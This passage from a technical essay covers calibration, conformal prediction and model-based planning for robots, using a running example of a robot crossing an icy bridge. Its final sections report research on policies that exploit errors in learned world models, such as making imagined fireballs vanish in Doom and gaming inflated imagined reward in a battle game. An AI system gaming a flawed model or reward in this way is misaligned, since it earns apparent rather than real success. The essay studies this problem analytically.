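Despite these theorems, scores can still be useful for rare hazards. The chance of a fall on ice is an ordinary probability, and a forecast of 0.5 for icy crossings gets the best expected result under a proper score. The difficulty is that icy crossings have little weight in an average over all crossings. Brehmer and Strokorb also point out that practitioners often need a high quantile or the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, and that scores work better for these than for the worst possible loss. *Distributional Regression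 with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists as a limitation that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

### Judging forecasts only on disasters

Scoring the model only on the crossings that end in a fall is a poor remedy, because a model that predicts a certain fall on every crossing would get a perfect score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem, which arises when people judge forecasters only after something extreme has happened.

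In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part $\mu$ and random noise, which makes up two thirds of the total variance. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$ and predicts it. An "extremist" always predicts $\mu + 2.5$. Over 10,000 outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On only the outcomes above 1.64, roughly the largest 5%, the perfect forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61.

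The extremist wins because most very high outcomes are partly due to luck, which a good forecast cannot include. The effect disappears when the noise is small enough, because very high outcomes are then mostly predictable.

Reporting a full distribution doesn't avoid the problem. Lerch and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Gneiting and Ranjan to explain why. If the true density is $g(y)$ and one multiplies a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome $y$, the density proportional to $w(y)g(y)$ gets the best expected score, instead of $g$. A forecaster who expects to be judged only on disasters therefore gets the best expected score by putting all the probability on disasters.

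Lerch and colleagues note that it is safe to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. The same is true of any condition known before the outcome, so engineers should select crossings with ice rather than crossings with falls. If they score the bridge model on all icy crossings, including those where the robot stayed upright, the best forecast will still be 0.5.

Some proper scores emphasize extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. In the simulation, one of these put the perfect forecaster back in first place, with 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. But a forecaster who ignored $\mu$ got 0.019, so the score hardly separated a good forecast from an uninformative one. When the test data contain no extreme cases, such scores also favour whichever forecast gives extremes the lower probability. On a test set without an icy fall, they would favour the model that most underestimates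 the risk.

This is now a practical dispute in weather forecasting, where learned models predict the next states of the atmosphere, though without any actions. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that three AI models predict too few record-breaking events and that a physics-based model misses the fewest, but that the ranking of the models depends on the score. One score counts only cases where a record occurred, so it ignores false alarms, which are the physics-based model's main source of error. *Beyond the record* (2026) objects to judging single-value forecasts on records at all, because even a perfect forecast of the average will fall short of them. It proposes checking instead whether a forecast gives a record a meaningful probability.

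*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) tested two AI models on record heat at 5,778 weather stations. Three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores were 7% to 10% better than those of the leading physics-based system. Still, 50% to 52% of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI models' ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based system.

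### Do rare errors matter to average cost?

One reply is that a planner should minimize average cost, to which rare errors add little. If a wrong choice costs at most $L$ more than the right one, and the rare state makes up a share $\rho$ of all trips, the error adds at most $\rho L$ to the average cost per trip. Suppose a fall only scratched the robot, with a penalty of 50. Crossing on ice would then cost 25 on average, 15 more than the detour. The mistake would add only 0.015 to the average cost per trip, so engineers could reasonably spend their time on something else.

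Calibration also limits the damage, because the pooled model gets the average loss from crossing right. It therefore never leads the planner to cross every time when detouring every time would have a lower average loss. If a fall meant a loss of 20,000, the pooled model would estimate an average loss of 12 per crossing, and the planner would always take the detour. With the dry-day model, the estimate would be 2 and the planner would keep crossing.

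The reply therefore works when losses are bounded and not too large, and the rare state stays rare. If a hard winter put ice on one crossing in ten, the average loss from always crossing would be about 50 per trip, but the pooled model would still predict 0.6.

It also assumes that later trips can make up for a loss. With the original costs, a fall counts the same as exactly 100 detours, which makes sense for a company that can buy another robot. Suppose instead that there is only one robot, and it has to make 10,000 trips, ten of them in icy conditions. If it takes the detour on ice, it has a 0.37 probability of surviving them all. If it always crosses, its chance of surviving is about 1 in 2,800. The difference of 0.49 in average cost gives little idea of this gap. Wang and colleagues point out that a limit on expected cost can still allow a rare catastrophe, and that a robot which discovers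 damage after physical contact cannot undo it. They also argue that preventing many minor contacts does not make a system safer if the chance of a catastrophe goes up.

The bound $\rho L$ is useful only if $L$, the largest possible loss, is known. $L$ is a max-functional, so by Brehmer and Strokorb's result no average score can check a model's estimate of it. Engineers have to get $L$ from knowledge of the robot, the bridge and what is below it.

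## Can stronger forms of calibration protect rare states?

Stronger forms of calibration can protect a rare state if engineers decide in advance which states to protect and have enough data from them. No form of calibration short of an exact model protects every rare state. Statisticians have proposed several requirements that are stricter than average calibration but weaker than exactness, which differ in whether engineers must name decisions, outcomes or groups of states.

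### Calibration under every weighting

One can write calibration as a condition on weighted data. Give each state and action a weight $w(S,A)$ of zero or more, pick a next state $s'$, such as a fall, and require

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w(S,A)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{S'=s'\} - \hat{T}(s'|S,A)\big)\Big] = 0.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{S'=s'\}$ is 1 when $s'$ happens and 0 otherwise, so the condition means that $s'$ happens as often in the weighted data as the model predicts. Average calibration requires this for every weight that depends only on the predicted probability. The pooled bridge model makes the same prediction for icy and dry crossings, so both get the same weight and their errors cancel.

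Policies visit states in different proportions, so each one a planner considers weights the data differently. This is a reason to require the condition for every possible weight, but only an exact model can meet that requirement. To see why, set $w=1$ wherever the true probability $T$ exceeds $\hat{T}$, and $w=0$ elsewhere. The condition then requires the average of a gap that is never negative to be zero, so the gap must be zero almost everywhere. The same argument where $T$ is below $\hat{T}$ rules out errors in the other direction. The model must therefore give the true probability for every state and action that the data distribution can produce.

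Any weaker requirement leaves out some weights. The model can then be wrong about a rare state if none of the remaining weights separates that state from the common ones.

### Calibrating for decisions

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, consider only errors that could lead to a different decision. Let $\hat{p}(X)$ be the predicted probabilities for an input $X$, $\ell(y,a)$ the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and $\delta$ a rule that picks an action from the predicted probabilities. A model is decision calibrated for a chosen set of losses and rules if, for all of them,

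$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat{Y}, \delta(\hat{p}(X)))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat{p}(X)))\big],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is an outcome drawn from the model's prediction and $Y$ is the real one. The left side is the average loss that a user of the model expects, and the right side is the average loss the user gets.

The user therefore knows the average loss in advance. Also, no other rule in the set has a lower average loss than taking the action with the lowest predicted loss. That rule minimizes predicted loss, and predicted and actual losses agree on average for every rule in the set.

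If the set contains all losses and rules, with any number of actions, the model has to be calibrated on its whole list of predicted probabilities at once. The data needed to achieve this can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues show that if users choose among only $K$ actions, the data needed grows polynomially in $K$, the number of outcomes and $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error. Their algorithm works as follows:

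1. Consider all the ways in which a loss function could divide the predictions into $K$ parts, one for each action, and find the division with the largest average errors.
2. Shift the predictions in each part by that part's average error.
3. Repeat until no division has a total error above $\epsilon$.

The loop ends after at most a constant multiple of $K/\epsilon^2$ rounds. The search in the first step is the hard part, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient in general. In practice, Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp divisions with smooth ones so they can search by gradient descent.

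One test of the method used a classifier for seven types of skin lesion and a hypothetical hospital deciding whether to treat each patient. Before recalibration, the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than its predicted loss, but afterwards the two almost matched. In another test, with 500 random loss functions and three actions, the gap between predicted and actual loss shrank within about five rounds, but the decisions improved only slightly.

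The pooled bridge model is perfectly decision calibrated because, as Zhao and colleagues note, any model that always predicts the overall average meets their definition with zero error. It gives the right average loss for always crossing and for always taking the detour. A rule that depends directly on the ice would do better, but the definition covers only rules that act on the predicted probabilities. Zhao and colleagues also caution that their guarantee applies to average loss, not to individual decisions.

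The tolerance $\epsilon$ is also a problem because it is relative to the largest possible loss. The dry-day model predicts an average loss of 0.1 per crossing, but the true average is 0.6. Because the largest possible loss is 1,000, this error of 0.5 passes any test with $\epsilon$ of 0.0005 or more.

### Calibrating for extreme outcomes

Engineers sometimes want correct forecasts of a quantity's most extreme values, such as very high repair costs. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that a forecast with the wrong tail can score almost as well as the true distribution. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that combining several scoring rules does not solve this, and proposes a calibration check for the tail instead.

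Let $F$ be the forecast distribution of an outcome $Y$, with $F(y)$ the forecast probability that $Y$ is at most $y$, and let $t$ be a high threshold. The check has two parts. Outcomes above $t$ should occur about as often as forecast:

$$\frac{P(Y>t)}{\mathbb{E}[1-F(t)]} \to 1$$

as $t$ rises towards the largest possible outcome. The forecast should also be right about how far outcomes exceed $t$ when they do. For each outcome above $t$, one calculates

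$$Z = \frac{F(Y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)},$$

which is the share of the forecast probability above $t$ that lies below the actual outcome. These shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Ordinary calibration does not imply tail calibration. In one example from Allen and colleagues, outcomes are uniform from 0 to 1. The forecast is uniform from −1 to 1 half the time, at random, and uniform from 0 to 2 otherwise. As in the example of the two shops, the errors cancel and the quantiles are calibrated overall. But as the threshold $t$ approaches 1, the true chance that the outcome exceeds it falls to zero, while the average forecast chance falls only to a quarter.

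Allen and colleagues found a similar problem in real rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They compared two methods that corrected the same weather model's output but assumed different shapes for the forecast distribution. Both were well calibrated overall. The one that used a logistic distribution scored about 1% better on a standard accuracy measure, so a forecaster who chose by average score would have picked it. However, it was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain because the distribution's tail was too light. The other method, which used a distribution from extreme value theory, was much better calibrated for heavy rain, although formal tests still found some errors.

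Engineers can also train models to have this property. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for tail miscalibration to the loss function.

Tail calibration helps with rare outcomes but not necessarily with rare states. A forecaster who issues the long-run distribution of outcomes every day is tail calibrated, even though the forecast does not distinguish a dangerous day from a safe one. A pooled forecast of repair costs on the bridge would therefore pass the check. Allen and colleagues also define a stricter version, which sorts cases into bins by information such as the presence of ice and repeats the check in each bin. This needs far more data, since each bin must contain enough extreme outcomes. Only about 400 of the 81,548 forecasts in their data set would have been above the highest threshold, 15 millimetres.

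### Calibrating within groups

Multicalibration checks calibration within groups of cases. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to prevent discrimination. For example, a lender's model might give everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. That prediction can be right on average for the community but too low for the members who would repay.

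The user first chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap. Within each group $S$, one takes the cases $S_v$ that received the same prediction $v$. The model is $\alpha$-multicalibrated if, for every group and every $v$,

$$\big|\,v - \mathbb{E}_{i\sim S_v}[p^*_i]\,\big| \le \alpha,$$

where $p^*_i$ is the true probability for case $i$. The formal definition also allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group.

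For a world model, a group can be a set of state-action pairs. If one group were "swerves", the quay model that ignored the robot's action would fail to be calibrated on that group, because it gives water a probability of 0.01 after a swerve when the true probability is 1.

The algorithm starts from any model and corrects one group at a time. For the pooled bridge model, with icy and dry crossings as the groups and $\alpha$ set to 0.005, it would work like this:

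1. Compare predictions with outcomes in each group. On ice, the model predicts 0.0006 and falls happen half the time.
2. Shift the prediction for icy crossings by the difference, to about 0.5.
3. Check all the groups again. On dry crossings the prediction is still 0.0006, while the true rate is 0.0001, but this error is within the tolerance.

The planner now takes the detour on ice and crosses when it is dry. With more groups, the loop may have to revisit earlier ones, because correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps it. The loop still ends, because each correction lowers the mean squared error by the share of cases involved times the squared gap. Correcting the icy crossings removes almost all of the difference in Brier score between the pooled model and the true risks.

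If every group makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, the number of labelled cases the algorithm needs is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}.$$

Squaring the number of groups only doubles the bound on the data required, but making the smallest group ten times rarer multiplies it by about 32, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. These are worst-case figures for an arbitrary collection of groups. For two groups that don't overlap, engineers can count the falls in each, and the main limit is how many icy crossings they have recorded.

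Computing time is also a constraint because it grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, in general, multicalibration is as hard as a learning problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution. Engineers therefore cannot simply list every group a small program could describe.

The guarantee also applies only to the named groups. Without an ice sensor or some substitute, the algorithm cannot identify which crossings are icy. Even if it can, a model that predicts 0.5 for every icy crossing can be calibrated on that group when gritted ice is safe and black ice is deadly. The flooded bridge has no recorded crossings, so there is no data for calibrating its predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues considered protecting every subpopulation, but concluded that this "would essentially require perfect predictions".

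### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds a set of outcomes that should contain the real one, without changing the model's probabilities. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps. Suppose the model predicts the robot's sideways position on the bridge.

1. Train the model on part of the data.
2. For each of the $n$ held-out cases, record the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
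3. Sort these errors and take the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. With 999 held-out cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 900th smallest.
4. For each new case, predict an interval that extends by this distance on both sides of the model's prediction.

The interval contains the real position with probability at least 90%. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. This argument holds even for a bad model, because its large errors produce intervals that are wide but still valid.

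The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out and new cases is equally likely. A planner can break this condition by taking the robot to new places.

Even when the condition holds, coverage is only an average over cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25. On the bridge, predicted ranges could cover 90% of all crossings but none of the icy ones, since those are only 0.1% of the total.

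### Why coverage at every point is out of reach

The stronger property is coverage in each state. For an interval $\hat{C}(x)$ based on input $x$, this means

$$P\big(Y \in \hat{C}(x) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for almost every $x$. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that no useful method can guarantee this for all distributions. If the inputs vary continuously, as an exact temperature does, the data almost never contain the same $x$ twice. They therefore can't rule out that outcomes at one particular $x$ are completely different from those nearby. A method that allows for this possibility everywhere has to produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every point.

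Barber and colleagues then asked whether it would help to weaken the requirement to coverage of $1-\alpha$ in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of cases. An easy way to achieve this is to run conformal prediction with an average miss rate of $\alpha\delta$. If a group with share $\delta$ had a miss rate above $\alpha$, its misses alone would push the average above $\alpha\delta$.

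Their main theorem shows that, apart from some randomized variants, no method can produce intervals shorter than this on average. The theorem holds for any distribution in which no single input value has positive probability.

On the bridge, 90% coverage in every group with a share of 0.1% would require an average coverage of 99.99%. Split conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 held-out crossings to produce a finite interval at that level. The interval may miss only 1 crossing in 10,000, but falls happen on 6 in 10,000, so it has to be wide enough to include a fall, even on dry days. A planner that refused any action whose interval included a fall would always take the detour, at a cost of 10 per trip, compared with 0.11 for taking the detour only on ice.

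Assumptions about the distribution can help. If outcomes change smoothly with the inputs, nearby cases are informative, and coverage can approach the desired level at each point as the data grow. But assuming smoothness is risky for hazards, which often begin abruptly, as at the freezing point of water or the end of a quay. The limits still apply to methods that make no such assumption, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes them as fundamental.

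Naming groups in advance also helps, as it does with multicalibration. If engineers run the procedure separately on icy and dry crossings, the guarantee holds for each group. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues calculate an error threshold for each group and use the largest threshold among the groups that contain the new case.

This works only if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. Barber and colleagues measure the collection's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. If the groups can separate almost every set of $2n+2$ points like this, where $n$ is the number of cases in the data, requiring coverage only in the named groups has no advantage over requiring it in all groups.

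Camera images can easily reach this limit. A natural choice is to group all images within some distance of a given image. The VC dimension of such groups is one more than the number of values in an image. A black-and-white image of 240 by 240 pixels has 57,600 values, so with up to about 28,800 cases these groups are no better than none. Engineers who want to calibrate by what the robot's camera shows have to compress the images first.

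The coverage level also has to match the stakes. Suppose ice caused a fall on 5% of crossings instead of half. A prediction set that left out falls would still be right on the other 95%, so it would meet a 90% target even within the icy group. But the expected loss from crossing on ice would be 50, compared with 10 for the detour. With these losses, the set needs 99% coverage on ice before a planner can ignore outcomes outside it.

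### Local calibration from camera images

Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, apply conformal prediction separately to different kinds of ground. Their method, OCULAR, corrects a simple model that predicts a robot's next state as a normal distribution. Their earlier method, LUCCa, divided the calibration data partly by the robot's position on a map, so it needed data from every new place. OCULAR uses what the robot's sensors show, so data from one icy road can help on another.

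The calibration data are transitions with depth images and semantic images, which label each pixel by surface type. OCULAR projects each image onto a flat map of the ground ahead, which a neural network compresses (to six numbers in the first experiment). A decision tree then uses these numbers and the robot's velocity and action to split the cases into regions, so that the model's errors are similar within each region. Split conformal prediction on a separate part of the data gives a threshold for each region. During operation, OCULAR finds the region for the current image, velocity and action, and scales the model's predicted uncertainty using that region's threshold.

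Engineers using OCULAR don't have to list the groups, because the tree finds them. But the groups are fixed before the final calibration, which uses data held out from building the tree. OCULAR therefore guarantees coverage within each group, and that guarantee depends on the tree having separated dangerous ground from safe ground.

The first experiment used a simulated point robot that accelerates in two dimensions. On slippery ground, its velocity and acceleration had 1.3 times their normal effect on its motion, and the model did not include this. Marques and Berenson tested OCULAR on each of four maps with slippery corridors, using calibration data only from the other three. The target coverage was 90%, and they compared the size of each prediction region with the smallest region of the same shape that would reach 90%. They also ran a planner 30 times on each map.

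| | No correction | One correction for all cases | LUCCa, data from the test map | OCULAR, data from other maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage on normal ground | 90% | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Coverage on slippery ground | 6% | 62–72% | 93–94% | 91–94% |
| Region size on normal ground (ideal = 1) | 1.0 | 40–53 | 1.1 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Runs completed without collision | 12 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

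The single correction applied split conformal prediction to all cases together. Its coverage was too low on slippery ground, where the robot needed protection, and its prediction regions were enormous on normal ground. According to Marques and Berenson, all the planner's candidate routes then appeared to end in collision, so it headed for the goal and failed to avoid obstacles. In these tests, the planner did worse with this correction than with none, even though the average coverage guarantee was valid.

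Results were similar on three simulated snow-covered roads with more realistic cameras. OCULAR covered 90–91% of outcomes on ice and completed every run. A version without the images covered only 76–82% on ice and collided in every run on one of the three roads.

These results are strong evidence that local calibration can help a planner, but the guarantee behind them covers only one step at a time. The planner looked eight or nine steps ahead, using a heuristic for which Marques and Berenson claim no guarantee. They also assume that obstacle detection is perfect and that ice is equally slippery everywhere. The test transitions, like the calibration data, came from a regular grid of states and actions. A planner chooses its own states and actions, so the transitions along its route may not be exchangeable with the calibration data. Marques and Berenson add that some settings of the neural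 network and the tree produce regions with coverage below the target.

Slippery ground was also common in the calibration data. The dynamics model had not been built for it, but if the single correction covered about 90% of cases overall, its coverage figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the cases were on slippery ground. OCULAR needs the robot to have crossed some ice before. In the first experiment, 70% of the data was used to build the tree, and each region had to contain at least 300 of those training cases. With the same split, about 70 of the bridge log's 100 icy crossings would be used to build the tree. Any region that included them would also contain at least 230 dry crossings, so the tree could not give the ice a region of its own.

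## Why does planning lead an agent towards the model's errors?

Planning leads an agent towards its model's errors in two ways. It changes which states the agent visits, so states that were rare in the data can become common. It also picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and a plan may rank highest because the model overestimates its value. Frauenknecht and colleagues use the term "model exploitation" for the resulting behaviour, which earns a high return in the model but a lower one in the real environment.

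### From wrong transitions to wrong values

Let $V$ be the true value of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat V$ its value in the world model. Assume that the rewards are known, so only the transitions can be wrong. In each state, compare the next value that the model expects with the one that the real environment would give on average, using $\hat V$ to value the next state in both cases:

$$g(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T}\big[\hat V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[\hat V(s')\big],$$

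where $\pi$ chooses the action. A positive $g(s)$ means that the model is too optimistic about what follows $s$.

In both the model and the world, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \gamma\, g(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[\hat V(s') - V(s')\big].$$

The last term is the same error one step later, in whatever state the real environment produces. Substituting the equation into itself again and again leaves only the gaps:

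$$\hat V(s_0) - V(s_0) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(s_0) + \gamma g(s_1) + \gamma^2 g(s_2) + \dots\big] = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[g(s)\big].$$

Here $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states that the policy visits in the real world, with a visit at step $t$ weighted by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. The result is exact. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a counterpart that uses visits in the model and values in the real world, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) derives a version for fixed-length tasks by the same substitution.

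The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ grows as the policy's value gives more weight to later rewards. If the model is too optimistic by 1 point per step on average, it overestimates the policy's value by 9 points when $\gamma = 0.9$ and by 99 points when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Such results are called simulation lemmas, and *On Training in Imagination* (2026) traces them to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. The original lemma bounds the value error using the worst transition error in any state. When only transitions are wrong, by at most $\epsilon_T$, the bound is $\gamma\epsilon_T/2(1-\gamma)^2$ for rewards between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_T = 1$, the bound is 4,950, although no policy's value can exceed 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) criticizes the original bound for vastly overestimating the error in such cases. The original bound is also the same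 whether the robot meets the bad state daily or never, while the exact identity weights each state's error by how often the policy visits that state.

### When rare states become common

Suppose the planner can also choose when the robot makes its deliveries. Early mornings have less traffic, which saves 2 points per trip, but 10% of early crossings are on ice. The pooled bridge model predicts the same risk of a fall at every hour, so the planner moves the deliveries to the early morning.

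Each crossing is a single step, so without discounting the factor in front is 1 and the value error is just the average gap. The pooled model is too optimistic by 499.4 on ice and too pessimistic by 0.5 when the bridge is dry. These errors cancel at the frequencies in the log, which is what the calibration theorem relies on, but under the new schedule the average is

$$0.1 \times 499.4 - 0.9 \times 0.5 \approx 49.5.$$

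The planner's choices put the robot on the ice more often, as a hard winter would. Crossing the ice saves 2 points per trip, but the actual loss is about 50 points per crossing, compared with the predicted 0.6.

An engineer might try to limit the damage in advance from the error on the training data. Let $\nu$ be the distribution of the data, and let $c$ be the largest ratio $d_\pi(s,a)/\nu(s,a)$ over all states and actions. No state can then receive more than $c$ times its weight in the data, so

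$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\big[|g|\big] \le c\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[|g|\big].$$

Ice has gone from 0.1% of crossings to 10%, so $c$ is 100. The average absolute gap in the log is about 1, which gives a bound of 100, about twice the actual error. The average has to use absolute values because the positive and negative gaps in the log cancel to zero, and multiplying zero by 100 would not reveal the error.

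Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound of this kind for the policy $\hat\pi$ that a planner produces. Write $J$ for expected total cost and $\pi'$ for any other policy one might compare it with. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{c_{\hat\pi} + c_{\pi'}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma\, C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot \epsilon_{\text{model}}.$$

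$C$ is the range of possible costs per step, $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the average error of the predicted distributions on the training data, and $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how far the planner fell short of $\pi'$ inside the model. They also constructed cases in which the two sides of the bound are equal, so it can't be improved in general.

The ratio $c_{\pi'}$ is unavoidable, because no method can reliably match a policy that spends its time where there is little data. The ratio $c_{\hat\pi}$ comes from planning itself. Engineers don't know $\hat\pi$ until the planner has run, so beforehand they can only assume the largest ratio that any policy could produce. Ross and Bagnell expect close to this worst case in practice. If the model underestimates the cost of a region with little data, planning sends the agent there. If the data include no samples from that region, the ratio is infinite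 and the bound provides no guarantee.

Collecting data evenly from all states and actions keeps the ratio finite, but the ratio then grows with the number of states and actions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) calls the same ratio "the critical bottleneck" of its guarantees. It notes that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one transition that an agent learns to visit repeatedly.

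### Choosing the best-looking plan

A planner can overestimate the value of its chosen plan even if the plan visits no unusual states. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis. In its simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is, on average, 0.85 higher than the option's true value.

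Although each plan's estimate is unbiased before the choice, the chosen plan's estimate is too high on average, because a plan is more likely to be chosen if its error happens to be positive. With 100 equally good plans, the best-looking one is overvalued by about 2.5 standard deviations of the estimation error. The supermarket planner of Malik and colleagues sampled 5,000 order sequences each day. With that many plans, the overvaluation would rise to about 3.7 standard deviations if the errors were independent.

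A world model's errors in valuing different plans are usually correlated, because many plans pass through the same predicted states. An error shared by all the plans raises or lowers every estimate equally, so it does not affect the choice. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the plan chosen from 100 is overvalued by about 1.25 standard deviations, half as much as if the errors were independent.

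Real differences between the options also reduce the effect, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they corrected the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. In that case the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

When all the plans are equally good, overvaluation causes only disappointment. It leads to worse decisions when the model is less accurate about some plans than about others. Suppose 50 familiar plans are each worth 10, estimated with errors of standard deviation 1, and 50 unfamiliar plans are each worth 8, estimated with errors of standard deviation 5. The highest estimate will be about 12 among the familiar plans and about 19 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will nearly always choose an unfamiliar plan, which is worth 2 less. Errors tend to be larger where data are scarce,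 so the planner favours plans that pass through rare states, and the agent then visits those states more often.

More search leads the agent further towards the model's errors. *On Training in Imagination* describes a similar pattern in learned reward models, where the gap between the learned reward and the true reward grows with more optimization.

### Why Bayesian estimates escape the curse

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Suppose the true values of the 100 plans also vary, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have the same standard deviation. The highest estimate then averages about 3.5, while the true value of that plan averages about 1.8. Half the variation in the estimates is noise, so a Bayesian who knows both spreads halves every estimate. This lowers the highest estimate to about 1.8, which is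 right on average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post that looks back on this work, mentions a similar article from a year later that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method can learn the spread of the true values from the options themselves.

The argument holds for any method of choosing. Let $D$ be everything the planner has observed and $m_i = \mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid D]$ the correct Bayesian estimate of plan $i$'s true value $\mu_i$. The planner computes its choice $i^*$ from $D$, so the choice adds no information beyond $D$, and

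$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*} \mid D] = m_{i^*}.$$

Average calibration is a weaker condition because it depends only on the predicted probability, while the planner also chooses on other grounds. On the bridge, the planner chose early mornings for their light traffic, but those mornings were also icier. A correct Bayesian estimate would account for the hour, because the planner can observe it.

Calibrating the estimated values on plans of the same kind would remove the curse in the example of the 100 plans, if the errors were independent. The correction would be the same halving. But a world model's log contains transitions from executed plans, and most of a planner's candidates are untried.

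Bayesian estimates avoid this problem only if the prior and the assumptions about the data are correct. A Bayesian who assumed that ice makes no difference to the bridge would estimate the same risk as the pooled model, and a planner using that estimate would make the same mistake.

### Policies that exploit a learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration of this in *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 runs of a random policy in a version of the video game Doom where the player must dodge fireballs, and trained a world model on the recordings. They then trained a policy entirely inside the model, scoring it by how many time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

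In early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that in some runs stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form anyway, the policy could move to make it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually fails because it visits states far from the training data. Their policy could also read the model's internal state, which made exploits easier to find.

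They then varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are, and trained a new policy at each level.

| Temperature | Average survival in the learned game | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survives for 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the policies with nearly perfect scores in the learned game. The top row is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks, because at a temperature of 0.1 the imagined monsters never fire, whatever the player does, so the policy had nothing to exploit or learn from. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence, but Ha and Schmidhuber did not report how often they occurred.

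Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured exploitation in much more detail, using a battle game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers. Kieto trained a policy inside a world model, in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, and tested it after every update in the real game against the game's built-in opponent.

On its training data, the model predicted the right number of tower falls. On real games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many falls as occurred, and the share of its predicted falls that were correct dropped from 71% to 29%. After 200 steps, its predictions of hero and tower health were worse than assuming that nothing would change. Kieto reports that the errors favoured the policy.

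In two training runs inside this model, the policy improved until it won about 30 of 60 real games from one side of the map, then dropped to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. Kieto looked for a warning sign inside the model and found none. Imagined reward, imagined deaths and three other measures each had a correlation with real wins of at most 0.37 in absolute value. In the real game, kills and deaths fell along with wins (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82) because the policy was learning to avoid fights. The model gave too much reward for safe activity, and the training reward penalized deaths, so staying out of fights looked rewarding.

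This is a single-author preprint about one game, and the opponent also wins every game from that side of the map when it plays against itself. Comparing the model's training data with the policy's own games still directly measures what the identity describes. The model had the right average rate on its training data but a large error where the policy went.

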